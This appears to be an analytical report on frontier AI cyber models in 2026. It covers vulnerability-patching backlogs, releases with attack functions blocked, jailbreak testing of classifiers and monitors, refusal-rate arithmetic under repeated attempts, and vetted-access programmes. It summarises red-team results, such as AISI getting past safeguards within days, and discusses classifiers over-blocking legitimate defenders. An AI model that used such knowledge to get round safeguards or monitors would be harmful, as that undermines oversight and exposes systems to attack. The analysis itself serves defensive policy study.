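In May, Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, but now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Its figures support this. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible vulnerabilities and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 had reached maintainers after such a review. Some of the others were already known, but many were waiting because Anthropic and the firms had too few people to report them.

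Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. This saves Anthropic's reviewers time but passes the work to maintainers, who are often volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as minor. In May, several maintainers had already told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

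Between the two sets of totals, maintainers patched about 23 of the reported flaws a week, while Anthropic reported about 149. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. This is a crude estimate, since maintainers will never fix some of the findings and Anthropic probably misses some patches. In May the company said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched, and maintainers had by then patched just 75 of the 530 serious ones reported to them.

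Companies can patch their own code much faster. Users of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. How quickly vulnerabilities are fixed therefore seems to depend more on who has to fix them than on having the best model.

VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes by November, 15 more than in early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the total of 629 also includes patches by maintainers who never replied to a report. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products,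 which outsiders can't count.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw the company had already listed under another entry. Anthropic had therefore counted some flaws twice, and it lowered several totals in November for this reason. VulnCheck also treats the roughly 1,700 findings marked as duplicates as a sign that other people fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, which is probably a misreading.

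Users may also remain exposed after developers patch a flaw. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to the versions people use. Anthropic cautions that its count of patches doesn't show how many users have installed them.

### When a delay pays

Holding a model back gives defenders a head start, which lasts from the day they get the model until attackers get a comparable one from any source. A system's repair time runs from the same day until the last important machine has the fix. Holding the model back fully protects the system only if its repair time is shorter than the head start.

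The developer can end the defenders' head start early by releasing the model, but can't extend it past the day a rival releases something similar without safeguards. ARI's *After Mythos* pointed out that Anthropic's restraint was voluntary and that little would reliably make the next developer do the same. The hold should therefore end by the time rivals catch up, and the developer has to guess when that will be.

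Suppose maintainers need two weeks to patch a flaw. If a browser then updates itself on nearly every computer within a week, the repair takes three weeks. Many organisations are much slower. Poireault's magazine, Infosecurity, reported in October that the rating agency Moody's had found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. If most of that time is spent on installation, the repair takes about 15 weeks. A head start of nine weeks, roughly the time from 7 April to early June, is more than enough for the browser but too short for the slower organisations.

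A delay can still be worthwhile if only some systems are repaired in time, because each repair removes a target. The developer then has to decide whether another month would bring enough repairs to justify making everyone wait longer for the model. Between May and November, Anthropic recorded about 100 open-source patches a month, and partners made an unknown number of others in their own products.

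### Two months in practice

The project was about two months old when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in its first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The delay was very probably worthwhile for software with a large staff and automatic updates.

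Open-source projects had too little time to patch their software. By 22 May, more than six weeks after the launch, they had patched about 6% of the flaws reported to them. The power and water suppliers that joined on 2 June had hardly any time before the public release, and they had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could begin.

Judged by the repair figures alone, two months was too short. But the June release ended defenders' head start only to the extent that attackers could get around the new model's safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It changed its mind later that month, so much of the case for ending the delay depends on whether the safeguards had improved that quickly.

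A comparable model without meaningful safeguards arrived about five months after the launch. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 built complete exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to reach this level within 6 to 12 months. One reached it in about three, so a plan that relied on the forecast would have run out of time.

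Five months is long enough for the 15-week repair in the example, but not for the backlog of flaws in open-source software, many of which were still unfixed when Z.ai released its model. Blanco also reports that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. That is mildly reassuring, though investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

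### What each side gains

A patch closes a flaw to every attacker, including those who would have found it years later. Defenders can also use a model to check new code before they release it, so some flaws never reach users. These gains last, while an exploit stops working on a machine once its owner installs the fix. Over several years, defenders should therefore benefit more than attackers where people keep their software up to date.

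In the short term, repair also helps attackers, because a patch reveals a flaw that remains on machines nobody has updated yet. Silvanovich suggests planning as though the first exploit appears as soon as the patch does, while admitting that this model is imperfect. Arghire (2026), in *Critical WordPress Vulnerability Exploited Immediately After Disclosure*, reported attacks on a flaw in the website software WordPress within hours of its disclosure. In open-source projects, attackers may not have to wait for the announcement. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from clues that are already public.

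A head start has to give users time to install patches as well as giving developers time to write them. If partners fix thousands of flaws just before attackers get a strong model, those fixes can help the attackers break into machines that haven't been updated. Publishing flaws on a deadline carries a similar risk, because it lets users take precautions but also tells attackers about flaws that may still have no patch. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers of software with overdue serious flaws 30 more days before it would publish them. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that these flaws had already passed a 90-day deadline.

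The project could make things worse for equipment that never gets patches, such as an old pump controller at a waterworks. If the controller contains a common piece of open-source code, attackers can study the patch released for other systems to find the flaw that remains in the controller. The operator can still use a head start to disconnect the controller from outside networks. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on a patch, such as safer default settings, stronger login checks and detailed logs.

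So far, there is little sign that attackers have made much use of the published flaws. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly registered vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found and knew of attacks on only two, one of them in the publishing software Ghost. VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but we would also expect few attacks if maintainers had fixed most of these flaws before attackers knew about them. The count also can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model in April.

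### Objections to Project Glasswing

VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity was struck by how little evidence Anthropic offered at the launch, and wondered whether the project was mainly a marketing campaign. The announcement did bring Anthropic a lot of attention. But the company promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45, and the totals it regularly publishes include the embarrassing gap between flaws found and flaws fixed. Garrity's criticism relies heavily on those totals. A better complaint is that Anthropic emphasizes the number of findings, which is weak evidence of safety if most of them are unverified or unpatched.

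A second objection is that the arrangement gives Anthropic and its partners a commercial advantage. The partners could secure their products with a model that smaller competitors couldn't buy, and Anthropic gained large customers who would pay once their credits ran out. Security companies also had reason to join the project. Nolan reported that shares in several of them, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell between 5% and 11% after news of the model leaked in March. Those two companies became launch partners. One reply is that any programme to protect the most widely used software would have to include the companies that make it. That justifies giving them access, but not letting Anthropic alone choose who gets it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work.

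Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as in cash, although there were too few people to check reports and write patches. Maintainers can use credits to draft fixes, but using them to search for more vulnerabilities lengthens the queue of reports.

The objection on behalf of small organisations is harder to answer. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. A small hospital or town council doesn't need the model to benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes a product it uses. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* makes a similar case for open-source software, which hospitals, banks and transport companies rely on. From August, business customers could also have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security without direct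 access to the model, according to SecurityWeek.

These measures help organisations that receive updates automatically or have their own programmers. A hospital with neither still has to learn that a patch exists, test it on equipment it can't easily switch off, and find someone to install it. It would have gained little from access to Mythos Preview because it lacks staff.

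## Releasing a model with its attack functions blocked

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with its attack functions blocked. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra in September. A partial release like this lets people use the model for ordinary purposes before maintainers have patched everything, and it gives attackers little as long as the blocks work.

### One model under two names

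Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same trained model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber blocks, went only to partners who already had Mythos Preview.

In the models' system card, Anthropic describes cyber blocks that work in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. When it finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a classifier that Anthropic trained on examples of harmful requests. The system uses both results to decide whether to block.

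In Claude's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request, and the user sees a notice. Software that connects to Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless the customer has arranged for the older model to answer.

In Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. The count covers every blocked subject, including biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Most customers therefore rarely notice the blocks, but people who work on software security every day presumably run into them much more often.

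The switch matters because Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at building exploits. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 built a complete exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers fired consistently across its cyber tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5 gave no uplift over Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. That conclusion covers only people who don't try to get past the blocks. On ExploitBench, the safeguards missed 3 of 410 runs and took an average of 27 turns to flag the others.

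Anthropic presented the blocks as its own choice. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, unlike its scaling policy, covers hacking and sorts the risk into two tiers. The company put Mythos 5 in the lower tier, for models that still need human help to complete large attacks, but added the blocks anyway because the model had done so well in tests.

The blocks are separate from the trained parameters, so someone who stole the parameters would have Mythos 5 without the blocks, whatever name Anthropic sold the model under. A partial release therefore also depends on Anthropic's security.

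### Testing Fable 5's blocks

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all cyber tasks, because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new one for each task. The company expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfect. It promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

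For most of the tests, Anthropic chose hacking tasks that its older models could usually complete, so if the tester failed, the safeguards were the likely reason rather than a lack of skill in the model.

| Tester | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and its lighter safeguards |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts; two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
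| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, an outside firm | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Exploited one Firefox flaw and completed some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | Got answers to single harmful questions within hours, and some multi-step attack work about two days later |

Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks with single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. This is good evidence that the blocks stop casual attackers, who mostly use methods that others have published.

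The evidence about determined attackers is weaker. Much of the testing used Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, and bounty participants could not fully automate their attacks. Anthropic did not consider the remaining 5% of tasks in its own test a serious weakness, because some of them were simple and had legitimate uses.

AISI's result is the most worrying because its testers made so much progress so quickly. They had some success within about three days, close to the limit of what Anthropic expected its safeguards to withstand, and they were still testing when the company released the model. However, they could not reliably get Fable 5 to complete a long attack, and they cautioned that their speed did not show how it compared with other models.

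### The layers around Astra

OpenAI had a harder case to make in September because it had rated Astra Critical. Among the disasters it wanted to prevent were a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system and a break-in at international financial systems that cost billions. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes several layers of protection:

1. Astra's training teaches it to refuse harmful cyber requests, including disguised ones.
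2. Fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns hacking or biology. If so, a slower model compares the content with OpenAI's policy and blocks high-risk answers. In some higher-risk uses, the system can pause an answer halfway while it checks.
3. OpenAI watches accounts for suspicious patterns. It can monitor an account more closely, make Astra refuse most dual-use requests from it, or close it.
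4. A further monitor looks for harmful actions that the user never asked for. It reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

The fourth layer is meant to prevent another incident like the Hugging Face break-in. The monitor runs at the same time as the agent, so the agent may do some harm before the monitor stops it.

When users didn't try to get past the safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw). With the permissions that OpenAI gives vetted defenders through its Daybreak programme, it completed 92%.

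OpenAI also tested the layers together. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that left Astra's hacking ability intact. They could see more of the safeguards' decisions than a customer can, but they found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated attackers, which could also read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with building exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them. One measured part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, not counting the attackers' own computing. Most criminals could not match that effort or access, but the search showed that weaknesses existed shortly before release.

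### What a refusal rate means when attackers can try again

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence interval for Astra is 88.4% to 94.4%, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

Other AI models had written the requests after being told to get past OpenAI's models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. The comparison probably favours Astra slightly, because OpenAI had designed the requests to defeat earlier models.

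An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. Suppose the model refuses each attempt with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − *p*ⁿ. The two refusal rates give these results:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, GPT-5.6 Sol | Chance of at least one success, Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
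| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99% |

On these assumptions, an attacker needs about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra's refusals and between two and three to get past Sol's. That is a real improvement, but an attacker could make 12 attempts in an afternoon.

Real attempts are not independent. The table overstates the danger if Astra refuses a particular request every time, because repeating it achieves nothing, and understates the danger if the attacker learns from each refusal. OpenAI therefore ran another test with attackers that adapt during a conversation. A model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any attempt, and Astra did better than earlier models.

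The 91.5% also leaves out the classifiers and account checks, because OpenAI tested the model alone. Suppose the classifiers stop 90% (an invented figure) of the harmful answers Astra gives. Each attempt then succeeds 0.85% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 8%. If OpenAI closes the account after three attempts, that chance falls to 2.5%.

This is the main argument for using several layers, but the calculation assumes that they fail independently. A request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the classifier. OpenAI trains the model and the classifiers separately for its biology safeguards to make shared failures less likely. The limit on attempts also works only while the company can tell that they come from the same attacker.

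A refusal rate doesn't measure damage. When a model fails to refuse, it may give anything from a slightly useful hint to a working attack, and one reusable jailbreak could do more harm than hundreds that work once. The rate also can't include jailbreaks that people invent after the release, so how quickly the company finds and fixes new ones matters as much as the score it published at release.

### What legitimate users lose

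A classifier may block legitimate users because it mistakenly flags harmless work, or because it correctly recognises dual-use work and blocks it even though the user is a defender. Better classifiers can reduce the mistakes, but the blocks on dual-use work are deliberate.

Anthropic accepted both drawbacks in order to release Fable 5 sooner. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. She expected harmless requests to trigger the switch to Opus 4.8 less often as testing continued.

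Even when classifiers interrupt only a small share of sessions, almost all of those sessions can belong to legitimate users. Suppose that 4% of a million sessions trigger the switch to a weaker model and that one session in 10,000 is an attack. If the classifiers catch all 100 attacks, they also interrupt 39,900 other sessions. The same problem arises whenever attacks are rare, which is why switching models is better than closing an account at the first alarm.

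Being limited to the weaker model can seriously hurt defenders. They sometimes need a proof-of-concept exploit to persuade a maintainer that a flaw is serious, and Opus 4.8 is far worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits. Anthropic sends people with dual-use work to Opus 4.8 and asks them to go through a verification programme. The 2.4% completion rate with Astra's ordinary settings is a success for the safeguards, but it also means that unvetted defenders can't use the model for most of the same work.

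Astra's safeguards can also interrupt work that has no obvious connection to hacking. Before the release, OpenAI warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks. A false alarm several hours into a task is much more disruptive than a refused question. Users of ChatGPT or of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when software uses the model through the API, the task stops.

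Some customers also lose privacy. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers and people who reach the models through other companies. It promised not to train new models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after that period in almost all cases. Anthropic wanted the records because some attacks become visible only across many requests. But a customer that sends Fable 5 its source code now has to trust Anthropic with a copy that may reveal unpatched flaws.

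OpenAI retains no data from some customers, as it promised them, so it can't always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a task. A developer that keeps less data has less evidence for investigating attacks and false alarms.

### Whether repair and attack can be separated

The US government ordered both Anthropic models offline within days of their release because of a reported jailbreak. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #173* that no safeguard could meet the government's demand. On this view, a model is either good at writing secure code or it isn't, and nobody can separate defensive from offensive skill that finely. Repairing a flaw requires knowing where it is, which is also the first thing an attacker needs to know. Anthropic would have to either stop blocking such requests or remove much of Fable 5's ability to program.

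The objection is largely right about finding flaws. If a defender and an attacker send the same request, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. It must either block both or help both, however strict it is.

The work of maintainers and attackers differs more after they have found a flaw. A maintainer writes and tests a patch, while an attacker builds a reliable exploit, breaks into someone else's network and moves from machine to machine. The maintainer may want a simple exploit to prove the flaw is real, but has no reason to break into a stranger's computers. A developer can therefore block a model from helping with most of the attacker's later steps and still let it help with much of the repair work.

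Anthropic and OpenAI both take roughly this approach and accept that it will block some defenders. Anthropic's classifiers cover exploits, other steps in an attack and some dual-use work. OpenAI also considers scale. For people outside its vetted programme, it restricts large-scale vulnerability research by agents, as well as exploits that combine several flaws. A programmer checking one project and a criminal searching thousands of programs may ask similar questions, but the model's developer can see that the criminal is doing more work.

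Neither company claims to have found a perfect line between attack and defence. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect them before people used them widely. This is more realistic than trying to separate attack from defence completely, and it doesn't force the company to choose between the two options that thezvi describes.

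The answer is convincing if most of a model's marginal uplift comes from building exploits and carrying out attacks. That was probably true of Mythos Preview, since other models could already find some of the same flaws. thezvi makes a similar point about the reported jailbreak, saying that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily identify the weaknesses Fable 5 had found.

The case for this kind of release would be much weaker if the model could find dangerous flaws that no other available model can find. Attackers would then gain a good deal from the answers that defenders need most, even if the model refused to build any exploits. Astra's discoveries of flaws in a hardened browser and operating system suggest that models are getting closer to this point. The developer of such a model would have to restrict some defensive work as well, or find out who its users are.

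### The pause of November 2026

The developer's safeguards can also be too weak for a partial release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive argued that people's ability to misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how it tests them. He also disclosed that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models and delayed some launches because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" more capable models required, as quoted by Johnson.

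According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic had other reasons for the six-week training delay, mainly to gain time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

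Both decisions required staff as well as time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

In June, Anthropic judged its classifiers good enough for Fable 5. The same classifiers could be inadequate for a stronger model, because each jailbreak can do more harm. If a new model lets an attacker do three times as much damage per successful jailbreak, the safeguards must let through only a third as many to keep the expected damage the same. A developer that improves its models faster than its classifiers will eventually have a model it can't safely release even with the attack functions blocked.

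Outsiders usually have to take a developer's word that no lesser measure would work, but Amodei's admission is more believable than most because Anthropic was giving up sales and criticising its own product. Still, the pause was not purely a sacrifice. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay appeared. The pause also fitted Amodei's political proposals, including his call, quoted by Ortutay, to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

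The passage on the classifiers gives no figure for the standard they missed and no date for meeting it. In June, Anthropic had published how many tasks its automated attacker completed, how long outside experts had tried, and what they achieved. If it published the same measurements for the delayed models, and the results it would accept, outsiders could judge whether the pause was necessary and when it should end.

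## Trusted access for vetted defenders

Since a classifier can't tell a defender from an attacker who sends the same request, a developer that offers trusted access also finds out who is asking. US officials wanted a similar scheme for the bird flu papers in 2012, but no agency was willing to run it. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own trusted access schemes.

### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a company's security engineer wants to use an OpenAI model to check whether flaws reported in the company's software are real. The company has to go through roughly these steps:

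1. Application. Any employee can start it, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the company's security skills, the work it has in mind and the account it will use.
2. Identity check. For individuals this includes a government ID and the kind of customer checks that banks make, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For a business, OpenAI may vet the organisation instead of each employee.
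3. Proof of authorised work. The company must own the systems it tests or have explicit permission to test them. OpenAI relies partly on legal attestations, formal statements that the work is authorised.
4. Account security. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have needed a physical security key, a small device that they use to log in.
5. Wider permissions. These are off by default. The company switches them on for particular employees or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the engineer then switches them on for a particular request.
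6. Logging and monitoring. OpenAI watches for misuse, and some safeguards continue to apply.
7. Withdrawal. OpenAI can return an account to ordinary access. An individual who doesn't set up a security key, for example, keeps ChatGPT but loses the wider permissions.

Proof of authorised work is the hardest of these to check. OpenAI can compare a face with a passport, but it can't easily find out whether a server's owner has agreed to a test. OpenAI also forbids members to resell their access or build it into products for customers. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission.

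### How OpenAI's scheme grew

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wanted to reduce the trouble its restrictions had caused honest users. Researchers who needed a still more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Members were still not allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work.

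OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the two levels of vetted access that the scheme had by May. Ordinary members used GPT-5.5 with fewer classifier blocks, for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. The safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group that defends critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

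In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removed the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to perform better on specialised tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at building exploits in ExploitGym but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

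OpenAI also measured how often each model completed requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference in this test because Sol itself still refused. The test left out the routine work Blue is meant for, so Blue could still be useful to defenders. Two tiers of the same scheme can carry very different risks, because access to Red would give an attacker a great deal of help with advanced attacks and access to Blue would give little.

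GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November for a limited number of Red customers. It also outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, so the highest level of access now provides a more capable model as well as permission to do more. Johnson reported that OpenAI had added stricter identity and account checks, more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI for high-risk requests.

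At the end of November the levels were as follows:

| Level | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | Any customer | Secure programming, code review and patching | Most work on exploits |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, businesses and government bodies | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older general models | Advanced attack work; the newest models keep their ordinary safeguards |
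| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and use of GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber; anything outside the approved work |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | The strongest cyber model | Anything outside the approved work |

In August, Blue covered OpenAI's leading general model, but membership alone changes nothing on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November. OpenAI is presumably more cautious because these models can do more damage, but many vetted defenders now get reduced refusals only on older models.

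### One request at three levels

In May OpenAI published examples of how its models handled requests to check a known flaw. An engineer might first want a proof of concept to run on their company's test system, and then to try it on a live server.

| Request | GPT-5.5, ordinary access | GPT-5.5, vetted member | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the proof of concept | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
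| Try it on a live server | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

OpenAI's examples cover four of these six results, and the other two follow from them. When the model refused, it offered safer help, such as checking whether the company was running an affected version. That may be enough for a company that only needs to know whether to install a patch, but not for a maintainer who doubts the report and wants to see the flaw demonstrated.

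Under the November rules, Blue covers sorting reported vulnerabilities and checking patches, so the engineer could probably get the proof of concept from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. A test on a live system would need Red. OpenAI said in August that Sol would still refuse some requests under Blue, such as attacks on production systems, even if the attacks were authorised.

In the live-server example, GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead even though the request gave the server's address but no evidence that the user had permission to test it. The model may be unable to tell an authorised test from a break-in, so at the most permissive level much of the protection comes from choosing the right members and monitoring what they do.

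### Anthropic's choice of partners

Anthropic chose its partners for the Mythos models based on how much harm an attack on them could do, and wrote in June that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. Many of the roughly 150 organisations it was adding maintain software that other organisations and governments rely on. For later rounds, it planned to prioritise more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers.

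Admitting the makers of important software is an efficient way to use a small number of places. When Anthropic admits the maker of a widely used operating system, millions of people benefit without applying, and about 200 partners are easier to supervise than thousands. But a talented researcher who maintains no important software has little claim to a place. That researcher can apply to OpenAI, whose open application process requires it to judge far more strangers.

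The two approaches have been converging. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. In June Anthropic planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program to give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks, and in October it introduced its three tiers for security professionals.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Red. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals. By the end of November it accepted only organisations for Red, though some individuals kept access as an exception. This means new applicants working alone can't get reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest models. The rule probably reduces misuse, because businesses are easier to hold responsible and have administrators who can restrict access. But it uses employment as a proxy for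 trustworthiness, and plenty of vulnerability research happens outside companies.

Rejected applicants also have little recourse. In August OpenAI offered no second attempt at verification and no appeal, and its support staff could not explain or change a result. Some secrecy about the reasons for a rejection is reasonable, because details would help an impostor prepare a better application. A second review by a person would reveal much less and could correct mistakes, such as a mismatched document.

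A small hospital may well qualify for Blue, but it may have nobody who could use it. On 3 September, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that it would commit $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that provide essential services. One pilot works through MS-ISAC, a US organisation that shares threat information with public bodies, including public hospitals. The pilot combines Daybreak access with guided training and hands-on help, though its first participants are defenders of public bodies and water systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

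Help Net Security also describes an earlier effort after attacks on US water systems. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access and technical help. The teams found and fixed problems while the water systems kept running, which suggests the approach can work where experts are present to help. Getting a subsidy is less certain. Applicants fill in a form, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying does not guarantee eligibility, money, model access or a timetable.

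The hospital could instead hire one of OpenAI's approved partners, which include Accenture, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps control of the model and agrees with the customer on the limits of each job. The hospital then doesn't have to pass the vetting or learn to use the tool. For an organisation without security staff, this is probably better than having its own account, if it can afford the partner's fee.

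A firm in a rival country may be denied access regardless of its record. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* that in July OpenAI was restricting access for higher-risk organisations and jurisdictions. But it has extended access to allies. Stan (2026) reported in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* that OpenAI opened Daybreak to Ukraine in September to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes access for NATO's core institutions.

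The firm's government could force it to hand over its access or findings, which is the argument for excluding it, and background checks on its staff can't rule that out. One argument against exclusion is that the firm may maintain software used elsewhere, including in countries that OpenAI favours. Vetted defenders abroad can search any open-source code the firm publishes and report what they find, but they can't search its private code. Exclusion also provides less protection than it once did, because the firm can download a strong open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

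### Who might get in

Insiders are the hardest people to stop by vetting, because their identities are genuine. An employee of a security company may pass every check, work honestly for a year and then use the model to attack a former employer. The company can limit the damage by giving access only to staff who need it, and OpenAI can look for unusual behaviour. But penetration testers break into systems as part of their normal work, so recognising misuse requires knowing which systems they had permission to attack. OpenAI bans attacks that exceed a member's permission, and its partners define the scope of each job, so an investigator can compare the logs with that scope.

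Individual members have to log in with a physical key, so a stolen password should be much less useful to an attacker. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires API requests to come from approved IP addresses, so a stolen API key should not work from elsewhere. These measures are weaker if the attacker has taken over a computer that an approved employee is already using. They also do not stop members from selling their access to the kind of illegal reseller the NCSC has warned about.

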